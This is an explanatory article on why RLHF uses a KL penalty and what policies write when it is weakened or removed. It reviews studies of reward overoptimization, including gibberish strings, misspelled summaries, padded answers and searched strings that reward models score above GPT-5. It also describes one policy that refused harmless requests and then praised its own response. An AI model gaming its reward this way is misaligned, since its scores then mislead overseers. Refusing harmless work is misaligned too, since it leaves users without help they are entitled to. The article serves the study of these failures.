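With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as t increases while the gain remains.

If c = 10 and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail, then at t = 1,000 the policy scores above t in 1% of its answers. Its average score rises by about 15 points, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it scores above t in one of every 100,000 answers, and its average rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above t is instead e⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the same procedure raises the average by 10 points with a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

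The result is more damaging to usefulness than to natural language. In the example where t is a million, the policy writes almost exactly what the reference model would in all but one of every 100,000 answers. A user would see ordinary prose, no more helpful than before training, and would probably never see the strange text that earned the reward. Low KL divergence therefore limits how often a policy can write something the reference model would not, even when the reward is badly wrong.

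The theorem also doesn't predict that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. A model with a limited answer length can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But the theorem still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Capping the reward would rule out the failure.

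Kwa and colleagues argue that the best policy's usefulness grows without bound as β approaches zero if error and usefulness are independent, both have light tails, and usefulness has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds for real reward models, and without it, the result can fail. Suppose usefulness follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes large random errors on answers of middling usefulness but none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average usefulness back to its starting level.

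### What real reward models' scores look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. They gave both models 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 answers written by Meta's chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores for random strings were close to a bell curve, as were Starling's scores for the chatbot's answers. Starling's scores for random strings were less clear, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail. The team gives more weight to the chatbot's answers because a chatbot is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

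Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's answers, and its log-probability under the chatbot was about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. Favoring the chatbot's better answers would raise the average far more for the same divergence. Using the same arithmetic as the invented example, the string would score higher than average answers after the penalty only if β were below about 0.0014.

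So even a modest KL penalty would be enough for this string. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a better search might find higher scores. The tests also measured scores, not errors, although a heavy-tailed error would usually make the score heavy-tailed too.

Overoptimization occurs in practice, even though light-tailed errors should prevent it if they are independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent and that answers with high error tend to have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF with imperfect rewards.

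Evidence also suggests that the explicit penalty is replaceable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using the penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence from the starting model. At the same divergence, a penalized policy may earn a higher score from the reward model, but its true quality is no better. The standard PPO algorithm also limits how far the policy moves at each step. The penalty may therefore be only one of several ways to keep a policy near a fluent starting point.

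## The case that small updates from a fluent model keep text natural

If a policy starts out fluent, learns only from its own answers and changes only slightly with each update, it should rarely produce the strange texts that a reward model would overrate. The scores of those texts would then hardly matter, and the KL penalty might be unnecessary.

### Strings that training never reaches

Without a penalty, the basic method changes the policy's weights in the direction

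∇J = E[ ( r(x, y) − b ) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where the average is over answers that the policy writes and b is the average score for the prompt. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in weights that most quickly makes answer y more probable. Answers that score above b become more probable and answers below it less so, while an answer that the policy never writes contributes nothing.

The invented gibberish string, with a log-probability of −240 nats, would dominate the best policy's output at a small β. But if a policy wrote two million answers while it was still close to the reference model, the chance of the string appearing at least once would be about 1 in 10⁹⁸. Training could only reach it through intermediate texts. An odd token with a probability of 1 in 160,000 would appear about 12 times at a given position in two million answers. If those answers scored above average, training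 would make the token more common, and answers with another odd token would start to appear in the samples, but if they scored below average, training would make them rarer.

So this explanation still depends on the reward model, though only on its scores for slightly strange text. Small updates also give little protection against failures that the policy can reach gradually. Stories with one extra cheerful word are common, and if each extra word adds a point, a policy can move from a cheerful story to "happy" written 24 times without taking an unlikely step.

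Some evidence suggests that a model stays close to where it started when it learns from its own samples. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, describes a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions with a low KL divergence from the original policy. In their experiments, training on the policy's own samples fully accounted for this tendency.

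The change needed to make a model accurate can be small. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. A policy that drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions is always right, and its KL divergence from the reference model is only log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Once every answer is correct, a reward for correctness doesn't push the policy any further. A reward model usually keeps pushing, because some other answer nearly always scores a little higher.

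### How PPO limits each step

PPO works in rounds. Once the reward model has scored a batch of answers, the algorithm estimates an advantage A for each token, which measures how much better the result was than expected. It then updates the weights several times on the same batch, trying to raise the average of

min( qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here q is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy generated it. The clip function replaces any q outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint, and developers usually set ε to 0.2.

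Suppose the policy wrote a token with a probability of 10% and an advantage of +2. At the first update, q is 1 and the expression equals 2. The expression rises with the token's probability until it reaches 2.4 at 12%, then stays there, so this token gives no further reason to change the weights. With an advantage of −2, the incentive to make the token rarer stops at 8%. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term and the correction continues. The limit is soft because all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can carry this one past 12%.

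When the round ends, the updated policy writes the next batch, and clipping measures change from that policy. A token that starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and becomes 20% more likely in every round passes 50% after 60 rounds, and no single round breaks the limit. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the reference model, so at β = 0.1 writing that token would by then reduce the reward by about 1.1 points, however gradually it had become common. The total movement that clipping allows therefore depends on the number of rounds. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman point out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that it also depends on the batch size, in a way that adjusting other settings doesn't fully offset.

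If training changes the policy only a little overall, a well-tuned PPO may not need the KL penalty. Any method that raises the reward while limiting how far the policy moves should then give reasonable results, and clipping already limits how fast the policy changes. Slow change also gives developers who keep collecting comparisons time to refit the reward model to what the policy now writes. The penalty would then matter mainly for keeping the reward model accurate and the policy exploring, and less for preserving the original distribution of text.

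But clipping and early stopping also keep the policy close to the reference model in short runs, so they act as implicit KL penalties. Their success is compatible with the Bayesian interpretation by Korbak and colleagues, in which the reference model is a prior that training should update only modestly. A short run that succeeds without an explicit penalty can show that the penalty is unnecessary, but distance from the reference model may still matter.

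### Training a small part of the network

Another way to restrict the change is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains only two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two smaller matrices at rank 8 together hold 65,536.

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used this method to train LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, with PPO. A group of language models compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The starting policy won 37.0% of the comparisons. After 100 steps, the policy won 47.5% with a KL penalty and 48.2% without one. By step 180, the unpenalized policy's KL divergence was about six times that of a policy trained with the standard penalty,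 but it still won 47% to 49% of the time.

Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA's frozen weights limit drift, as the penalty would. They couldn't test this directly because they lacked the hardware to train the whole network without a penalty. LoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can move but not how far, so it sets no firm limit on drift.

The best win rates came at a KL divergence of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 per token, or 10 to 24 nats for an answer of 200 tokens. In this range the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, which is what one would expect from small changes. If the probability of each answer shifts from ρ to ρ + δ, then

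reward gain = Σ δ r  and  KL ≈ ½ Σ δ²/ρ

so doubling every δ doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. To see what happened further out, the team reversed the sign of the penalty and rewarded the policy for moving away from the reference model. Beyond about 0.16 per token, the reward model's score leveled off or began to fall. That is modest evidence that a reward model marks down drifting text, at least when the policy isn't moving solely in search of a higher score.

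### Gradient regularization and reference resets

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the penalty on fully trained networks. They used Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes and learned reward models fitted to the choices of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The policies followed written instructions under four conditions:

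- no regularization;
- a KL penalty;
- a KL penalty with reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals;
- gradient regularization, with no KL penalty.

The team tuned each method's strength separately and stopped runs early based on their win rate in training. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the policies' answers with reference answers.

| Condition | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
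|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The unregularized policies started out fluent, trained on their own answers and made small updates, which is everything this explanation relies on. They did not benefit from PPO's clipping, because the team made only one update per batch, so q was always 1. The two smaller models barely improved. Win rates don't show whether the answers were unnatural or just unhelpful, but a fluent start and a low learning rate were not enough to make the reward useful.

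Gradient regularization got better results without penalizing distance from the reference model. It maximizes

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average score, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient and γ sets the strength of the second term. The second term favors weights around which the score changes slowly. To estimate its effect, the team computes the gradient at the current weights and again after a tiny step along it.

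The argument for doing so is that a sharp peak in the score is probably a mistake. If adding a few brackets raises an answer's score by three points and barely changes its meaning, the reward model is more likely to be wrong than the answer is to have become much better. Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose the true quality of two similar answers differs by at most 0.1 points, while their scores differ by more than 3. Each such pair then adds at least

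2 ( σ(3) − σ(0.1) )² ≈ 0.37

to the reward model's expected loss. A policy on a flat part of the score rarely writes such pairs, so the scores it receives should be more accurate. In one experiment, strong gradient regularization made the reward model more accurate on the policy's answers than it had been at the start of training.

The proof connecting flat weights to flat scores treats answers as points in a continuous space, which texts are not. It also requires a measure of distance between answers that nobody has defined for language. The method can also fail if a reward model overrates a whole region of similar texts by about the same amount, because that leaves no sharp peak to avoid. In all three full repeats with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets beat it once, in the repeat with the most accurate reward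 model.

The resets are informative because they let the policy move further from the original model. Each period multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k periods the best policy is

πₖ(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) exp( k r(x, y)/β )

which is the same as under a single penalty of β/k. Starting at β = 0.3, twelve periods would bring the best policy to the threshold of 0.025 at which the invented gibberish string takes over. In practice the resets helped. On a summarization task, the team used a larger reward model in place of human judges, and resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. Lowering β from the start, or gradually during training, didn't match this. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient shrank late in each period, after the score had stopped rising, and that the reward model's error on the policy's answers shrank with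 it. How the policy moves therefore seems to matter as well as how far.

### Training without a KL penalty in 2026

By 2026 many developers had dropped the penalty when training with verifiable rewards, which come from a rule such as whether the final answer is correct, though it remained common in RLHF. Lambert says verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert's group found that a small penalty made collapse less severe in TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, but also lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final version. Accounts of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 conflict. Ackermann and colleagues list it among the models that kept the penalty, while Lambert says the recipes from K2 to K3 had neither a penalty nor a reference model.

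Ackermann and colleagues' results with school arithmetic problems fit this pattern. With a rule-based reward, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without regularization and 44.2% with a KL penalty. A model three times as large reached 72.9% without regularization and 72.4% with the penalty.

Such comparisons depend on how developers implement the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that one common version exerts no pull towards the reference model on average. If the training program differentiates log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) directly for sampled answers, the average gradient is

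Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

because ρ is fixed and probabilities always add up to one. What remains is noise, and some runs with this version became unstable. Subtracting the same logarithm from the reward gives the correct gradient. A run "with KL" may therefore be a poor test of the penalty.

Shah and colleagues also found that a KL term can stabilize asynchronous training, where the policy learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote. Long tasks with many tool calls make this delay between writing and learning more common. According to Lambert, the main concern in these systems has become drift from the policy that wrote the samples, and newer methods discard updates for tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since sampling. Like PPO's clipping, these methods limit recent change but not the total distance from the reference model.

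### What happens in longer runs

Small steps delay drift, but they don't prevent it if the reward keeps pushing the model in the same direction. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes overoptimization as a recurring pattern in RLHF runs, in which other evaluations peak and then decline. Its examples of the resulting text include wordy, confident answers and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied overoptimization in runs without a penalty. Sun and colleagues saw a similar decline with LoRA, where win rates fell once the KL divergence passed its best range.

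A long training run can also remain stable without a KL penalty. Lambert shows a run in which OLMo 2, a seven-billion-parameter model, trained on about a million answers with a verifiable reward and β set to zero. The reward climbed, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. This supports the idea that training a model on its own samples limits drift, although the reward depended only on the final answer, so strange text around it earned nothing extra.

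Ackermann and colleagues got a very different outcome when they replaced the rule with a small language model as judge. They gave the judge the correct solution and had it score each answer from 1 to 5. Without regularization, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy soon learned to add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and its scores rose sharply while its accuracy peaked early. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% accuracy before training to 1.9% without regularization, but reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. The judge was a prompted language model, and a reward model fitted to human choices might have been less likely to reward the brackets. But the policy started out fluent and learned from its own answers in small steps, and it still ended up producing text that nobody would write.

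## What policies write when the KL penalty is weak or removed

The most direct test of the three explanations is to weaken or remove the KL penalty, train for a long time and read what the policy writes. The outcome depends heavily on the reward. Some runs use the kind of reward model at issue here, a network trained on choices between whole answers, while others use a classifier or formula that nobody designed to recognize good writing. Many papers report only scores and win rates, which can fall as far for a fluent wrong answer as for nonsense.

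### One string for every prompt

Ziegler and colleagues report the clearest case of gibberish. They gave a GPT-2 model short excerpts from books and trained it, without a KL penalty, to write the next 24 tokens. The reward was the log odds that a text is positive. In every published sample, the policy continued the excerpt with the same string, which starts "! These These These sound flowed instantly" and ends by repeating "easily". Its average reward was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being positive.

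This output is both gibberish and collapsed, so the team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many texts. They set the target at 30 nats, about as much variety as picking uniformly from ten trillion strings. The continuations then varied between samples but were still nonsense, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and the average score was again about +8.0. So loss of variety doesn't explain the gibberish. With the same reward and a KL penalty, the policy wrote sentences such as "He was a real hero to the people in town."

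The reward in these runs was a six-layer network trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. People wrote both kinds of review, so the task would not teach the network to score nonsense low. The experiment is so only weak evidence about reward models trained on human choices. It is stronger evidence against the idea that small updates are enough to keep a policy's text fluent, because the policy started out fluent, learned from its own samples and was trained with PPO.

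A bug accidentally tested the KL penalty in a run with human labelers. It flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever the labelers would rate lowest. Ziegler and colleagues would normally expect a flipped reward to produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty term, and the combined effect still pulled the policy towards natural language. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Because the policy was being trained to lower the reward model's score, the reward model can't have been what kept the text readable.

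### Summaries that kept the topic and lost the grammar

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran a closer test. Their reward models learned from labelers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, judged by how faithfully each summary conveyed the post to someone who can't read it. When a policy was trained with a normal KL penalty, labelers rated its summaries above those of a supervised model of the same size for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

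To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, the team trained several policies against an earlier version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with those the original posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually labelers tended to prefer the summaries less when the model predicted they would prefer them more.

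The paper prints examples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Every published example contains three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls". Most also include a request for a change in somebody's behavior or "policy" and a swear word or two.

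Stiennon and colleagues call these summaries low quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", but note that they still give the rough gist of the post. A reader can tell that one is about a landlord who won't repair a fridge and another about a girlfriend who keeps talking to her ex. Ziegler's policy failed differently, writing the same happy string for every excerpt. Such a string can raise a sentiment score whatever comes before it, but a reward model trained to judge summaries scores each one against its post, so a single string for all posts would presumably score badly.

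Tests on ordinary summaries suggest the same. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their later reward models scored the original higher 92.9% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 97.2% at 6.7 billion. When people made small improvements to a summary, the models scored the improved version higher 79.4% and 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. But when the improvement made a summary shorter, the larger model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A bias toward length could help explain why the overoptimized summaries were so long.

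So this learned reward kept summaries on topic much better than it preserved spelling and grammar. The drifted style does resemble some human writing. Reddit users write "pls halp", and one human summary that Ziegler and colleagues reproduce from Reddit reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A reference model trained on such summaries gives misspellings some probability, and a reward model's training data may include a few comparisons in which a misspelled summary was preferred.

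Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether probability under the supervised model predicts which summary people prefer. For pairs written by the policies trained with human feedback, this probability matched labelers' choices no more than half the time, while the reward model matched them 62% of the time. Among fluent summaries, closeness to the reference model gave no useful information about quality. If the KL penalty helps, it must do so by keeping the policy away from text that the reward model scores inaccurately.

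### Scaling laws for overoptimization

Human labelers are too expensive to consult about every policy in a large experiment, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better of two answers to a written instruction, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model, using PPO with the KL penalty set to zero, and tracked the gold score.

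The gold score rose and then fell, and one formula fitted the curves well:

R(d) = d ( a − b log d )

R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak lies at

d* = exp( a/b − 1 ), where R(d*) = b d*

The gain returns to zero when log d = a/b, which is at 2.72 times d*. A policy has therefore lost everything it gained once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of a and b. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run peaks at step 1,000, then by this formula its gain returns to zero near step 2,700.

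Larger reward models delay the decline in gold score. The constant a was nearly the same for all of them, while b shrank steadily as the reward model grew. In an invented example with a at 1 and b at 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20 nats. With b at 0.3, it peaks at 3.1, at 106 nats. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

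The formula also gives a rough estimate of what fresh labels are worth. If developers divide the training into k rounds and fit a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

R(d) = d ( a − b log( d/k ) )

provided that a and b stay the same and the distances add up. The peak then moves out to k times d*, so four rounds would allow a KL divergence 16 times as large. Gao and colleagues expect this to break down when the rounds become very short.

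Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a separate experiment and found that it acted like early stopping, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* also reports. At a given KL divergence, the penalty only widened the gap between the training score and the gold score, so they used no penalty in their other runs. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert instead holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, although training may need more steps to reach that divergence.

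A high gold score doesn't prove that text is human-like, because the gold model is itself a reward model, built from the same family of language models as the ones under test. If both overrate the same strange text, the gold score will not fall. The paper's printed answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show how unreliable the gold score can be. They come from best-of-n sampling, where the starting policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes as a "structural vulnerability", with a higher gold score of 0.55.

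The paper's printed answers selected using the reward model are all grammatical, while the one printed without any selection is a garbled passage about mussels. Best-of-n can only select from what the starting model already writes, and even at 30,000 samples its KL divergence from that model is only about 9.3 nats. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but the paper prints no text from those runs.

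Still, the decline in the gold score mildly supports the first explanation. A reward model that the policy wasn't trained against gave its answers lower scores as they got worse. Lambert describes a similar result from Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the model used for training no longer carried over to the other. At least part of what a policy learns late in training must therefore be specific to one network's errors.

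### Readable text that is wrong or padded

Removing the KL penalty doesn't always damage the language. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2-style model to combine three or four numbers into a target, such as 24, and write out each step. A program could check every answer, and the team also trained a reward model on answers the program had graded.

With the program's grades as the reward and no KL penalty, accuracy kept rising. With the reward model, a strong KL penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weak one let its performance drop. The team replaced the KL penalty with a rule that gave an answer −40 points if any token fell outside the most probable 95% of the reference model's choices. With this rule, accuracy rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. In a run with neither the rule nor a KL penalty, accuracy quickly fell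 to zero.

The published answers from the unrestricted run are well formed. Asked to make 24 from 3, 7, 4 and 2, the policy multiplied 3 by 7, subtracted 2 from 4 and added the results to get 23. Each step is correct but the answer is wrong, and the reward model still gave it 4.2 points. One solution that did reach its target scored 8.9, although its printed version includes the step "7-7=1", which is either a misprint or an error that the checking program missed. As training went on, the policy tended to settle on wrong answers with moderate to high scores.

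The intact format is weak evidence about human language, since this model had only learned to write arithmetic. The result is more useful as a warning about the KL penalty. A policy can keep to tokens that are probable under the reference model and still become useless, because a wrong digit is often as probable as the right one.

Padding is a more familiar problem. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained LLaMA 7B models with LoRA and a KL penalty on three kinds of task, and answers became longer in all of them. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length:

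reward = 1 − | length/L − 1 |

where L is a target number of tokens. The win rates in the table are against the starting model, with a group of language models as judges.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after training on the learned reward | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
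| Win rate, learned reward with KL penalty | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward with KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, length reward without KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

On web questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The length formula did about as well as the learned rewards on all three tasks, though judges that favor long answers may have helped it. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest, which won only 48% of the time on web questions, so training for length must have changed the answers in other ways too. They suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler and leads the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

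The last row is the most relevant to drift. These policies had no KL penalty, and their reward would have scored gibberish of the right length just as highly. They still won at least half of their comparisons with a fluent model, which would have been hard to do with gibberish. They probably stayed readable because two answers of equal length earn the same reward, so training does not systematically make odd words more common. LoRA may also have limited the change. Removing the penalty therefore does not make text incoherent unless something in the reward also favors strange text.

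### Runs with newer reward models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model using PPO with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). The reward model, fitted to a public set of preference pairs, picked the preferred answer in that set about 70% of the time. After one pass through about 33,000 prompts, the policy won 0.37% of its comparisons with the starting model. Its average score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 4.6 to 1.9, and its answers more than doubled in length.

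A win rate that low means the answers were almost worthless. Fu and colleagues name repetition and needless length as typical results of reward hacking, but the win rate alone doesn't show whether these answers were gibberish or fluent and useless. Unlike the Amazon classifier, this reward model had the advantages of starting from a modern pretrained network and learning from comparisons of whole answers, but the policy still found text that the reward model overrated.

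A stronger penalty helped. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate. So did a cap on the reward. The team's preferred remedy replaces the raw score with

σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

where y′ is an answer from the reference model, so the reward becomes the predicted chance that a person would prefer the new answer. With β still at 0.005, the policy won 70.8% of comparisons after an adjustment for length.

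Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward and that large rewards can destabilize. The new reward also gives the KL penalty more weight at the same β. The reward starts near 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so a policy can gain at most about half a point, which at this β offsets the penalty on 100 nats of improbability. A raw score that rises by five points would offset the penalty on 1,000 nats.

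The team repeated the comparison on human preference data with four starting models. With the raw score, Gemma 2 9B began to win less often after about 1,500 steps, while its score kept rising. About 1,000 steps later, the score collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B followed a similar course. At that stage the reward model was giving the policy's text low scores, as the first explanation predicts, but training no longer corrected the policy. Low scores for bad text only help if the training algorithm can still learn from them. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with no obvious collapse, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

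Results from other recent runs differ on how much the penalty helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary reward model did much worse without a KL penalty. With a reward model retrained to give cautious scores, PPO did better without the penalty. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the penalty didn't solve the problem. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a gold judge that scores answers from 0 to 9, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. They trained three policies against these smaller judges without a KL penalty.

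Most of the policies eventually scored close to 9 with the judge they trained on, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The team also trained judges that reason in writing before they give a score. Policies trained with these judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, and GPT-4.1 preferred one policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers read the answers and found that this policy refused harmless requests and then vouched for its own response. The text was mostly readable English, but it wasn't useful. A KL penalty is poorly suited to stopping this habit because the penalty is small when a policy always writes something that the reference model writes occasionally, as with the ellipses in the translation experiment by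 Pang and colleagues.

### Which rewards led to which kinds of drift

| Reward | KL penalty | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon review classifier (Ziegler and colleagues) | None | Gibberish, with one string for every prompt |
| Reward model trained on choices between summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Weak | Misspelled summaries on a fixed pattern, with the topic intact |
| Reward model trained on general preference pairs (Fu and colleagues) | Weak | Answers more than twice as long, which almost never beat the starting model's |
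| Reward model trained on graded puzzle answers (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | None | Well-formed sums that missed the target |
| Language model judge that reasons before scoring (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | None | Readable refusals with praise for themselves |
| Length formula (Singhal and colleagues) | None | Text about as good as the starting model's, or slightly better |

Only one reward led to the same gibberish for every prompt, and it came from a classifier whose training did not require it to distinguish coherent text from gibberish. With rewards trained to judge whole answers, policies usually preserved more, such as the topic of a post or the format of a solution, but they did not reliably write natural prose. The summaries are the best evidence for this, because their reward was learned from human choices and the paper includes the text. In the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues,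 where a language model was the judge, the policy similarly produced brackets and invented HTML tags.

These runs differ in their starting models, algorithms and length of training, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that drift depends on the particular errors of each reward. The length formula did not score word choice, and the wording changed little. The summary reward model apparently scored a certain kind of breathless complaint too highly, and the policy wrote that complaint in summaries about gymnastics, fridges and girlfriends.

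## Gibberish found by search compared with random gibberish

Training runs expose only the reward model errors that a policy happens to reach. Researchers therefore search directly for high-scoring text to find out how badly a reward model can misjudge gibberish. They have found gibberish that leading reward models score far above good answers, even though the same models usually give random tokens very low scores. But a search may find text that ordinary training from a fluent model would never produce.

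### Scores for random and optimized strings

Zhang and colleagues tested two eight-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork family. One is the Llama-based model that scored the Czech string above GPT-5's answer, and the other is built on Alibaba's Qwen3. For each of 100 prompts, the team scored one answer from GPT-5, eight strings of 2,048 random tokens, and eight strings from each of two searches. The searches used reinforcement learning to seek high scores from the reward model, with no constraint to keep their output in natural language. The table gives average scores and the share of strings that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

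| Text | Llama model, average | Llama model, share above GPT-5 | Qwen model, average | Qwen model, share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| First search | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Second search | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama model, all 800 strings from the second search scored higher than GPT-5. The average gap is 26.3 points, which implies predicted odds of more than 200 billion to 1 that a person would choose the gibberish. The gaps on the Qwen model are smaller, at 8.7 and 6.7 points, but still imply odds of hundreds or thousands to one. Eight of the 800 random strings also scored higher than GPT-5 on the Qwen model.

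The strings are easy to recognize as gibberish. One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama model gave GPT-5's story 30.63 points and gave 43.75 to a string that repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. For the same prompt, the Qwen model gave GPT-5's story 14.38 and gave 15.56 to a jumble of Chinese phrases, the German word *jetzt* ("now") and the term "LoginPage".

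Before training, the strings from the second search on the Llama model averaged −18.15, well below random tokens, and only nine of 800 beat GPT-5. The average then rose by about 62 points as the search optimized for the score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model overrates particular patterns that the search has to find, rather than unfamiliar text in general.

Some of those patterns score well only at great length. The team cut strings from the first search on the Llama model at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the shortened versions. The shortest had negative scores, and longer ones had modest positive scores. The average was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but above +30 at the full 2,048. This is possibly because the search received a score only for whole strings, so its training did not require shorter pieces to score well. A search for short strings might have found different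 ones.

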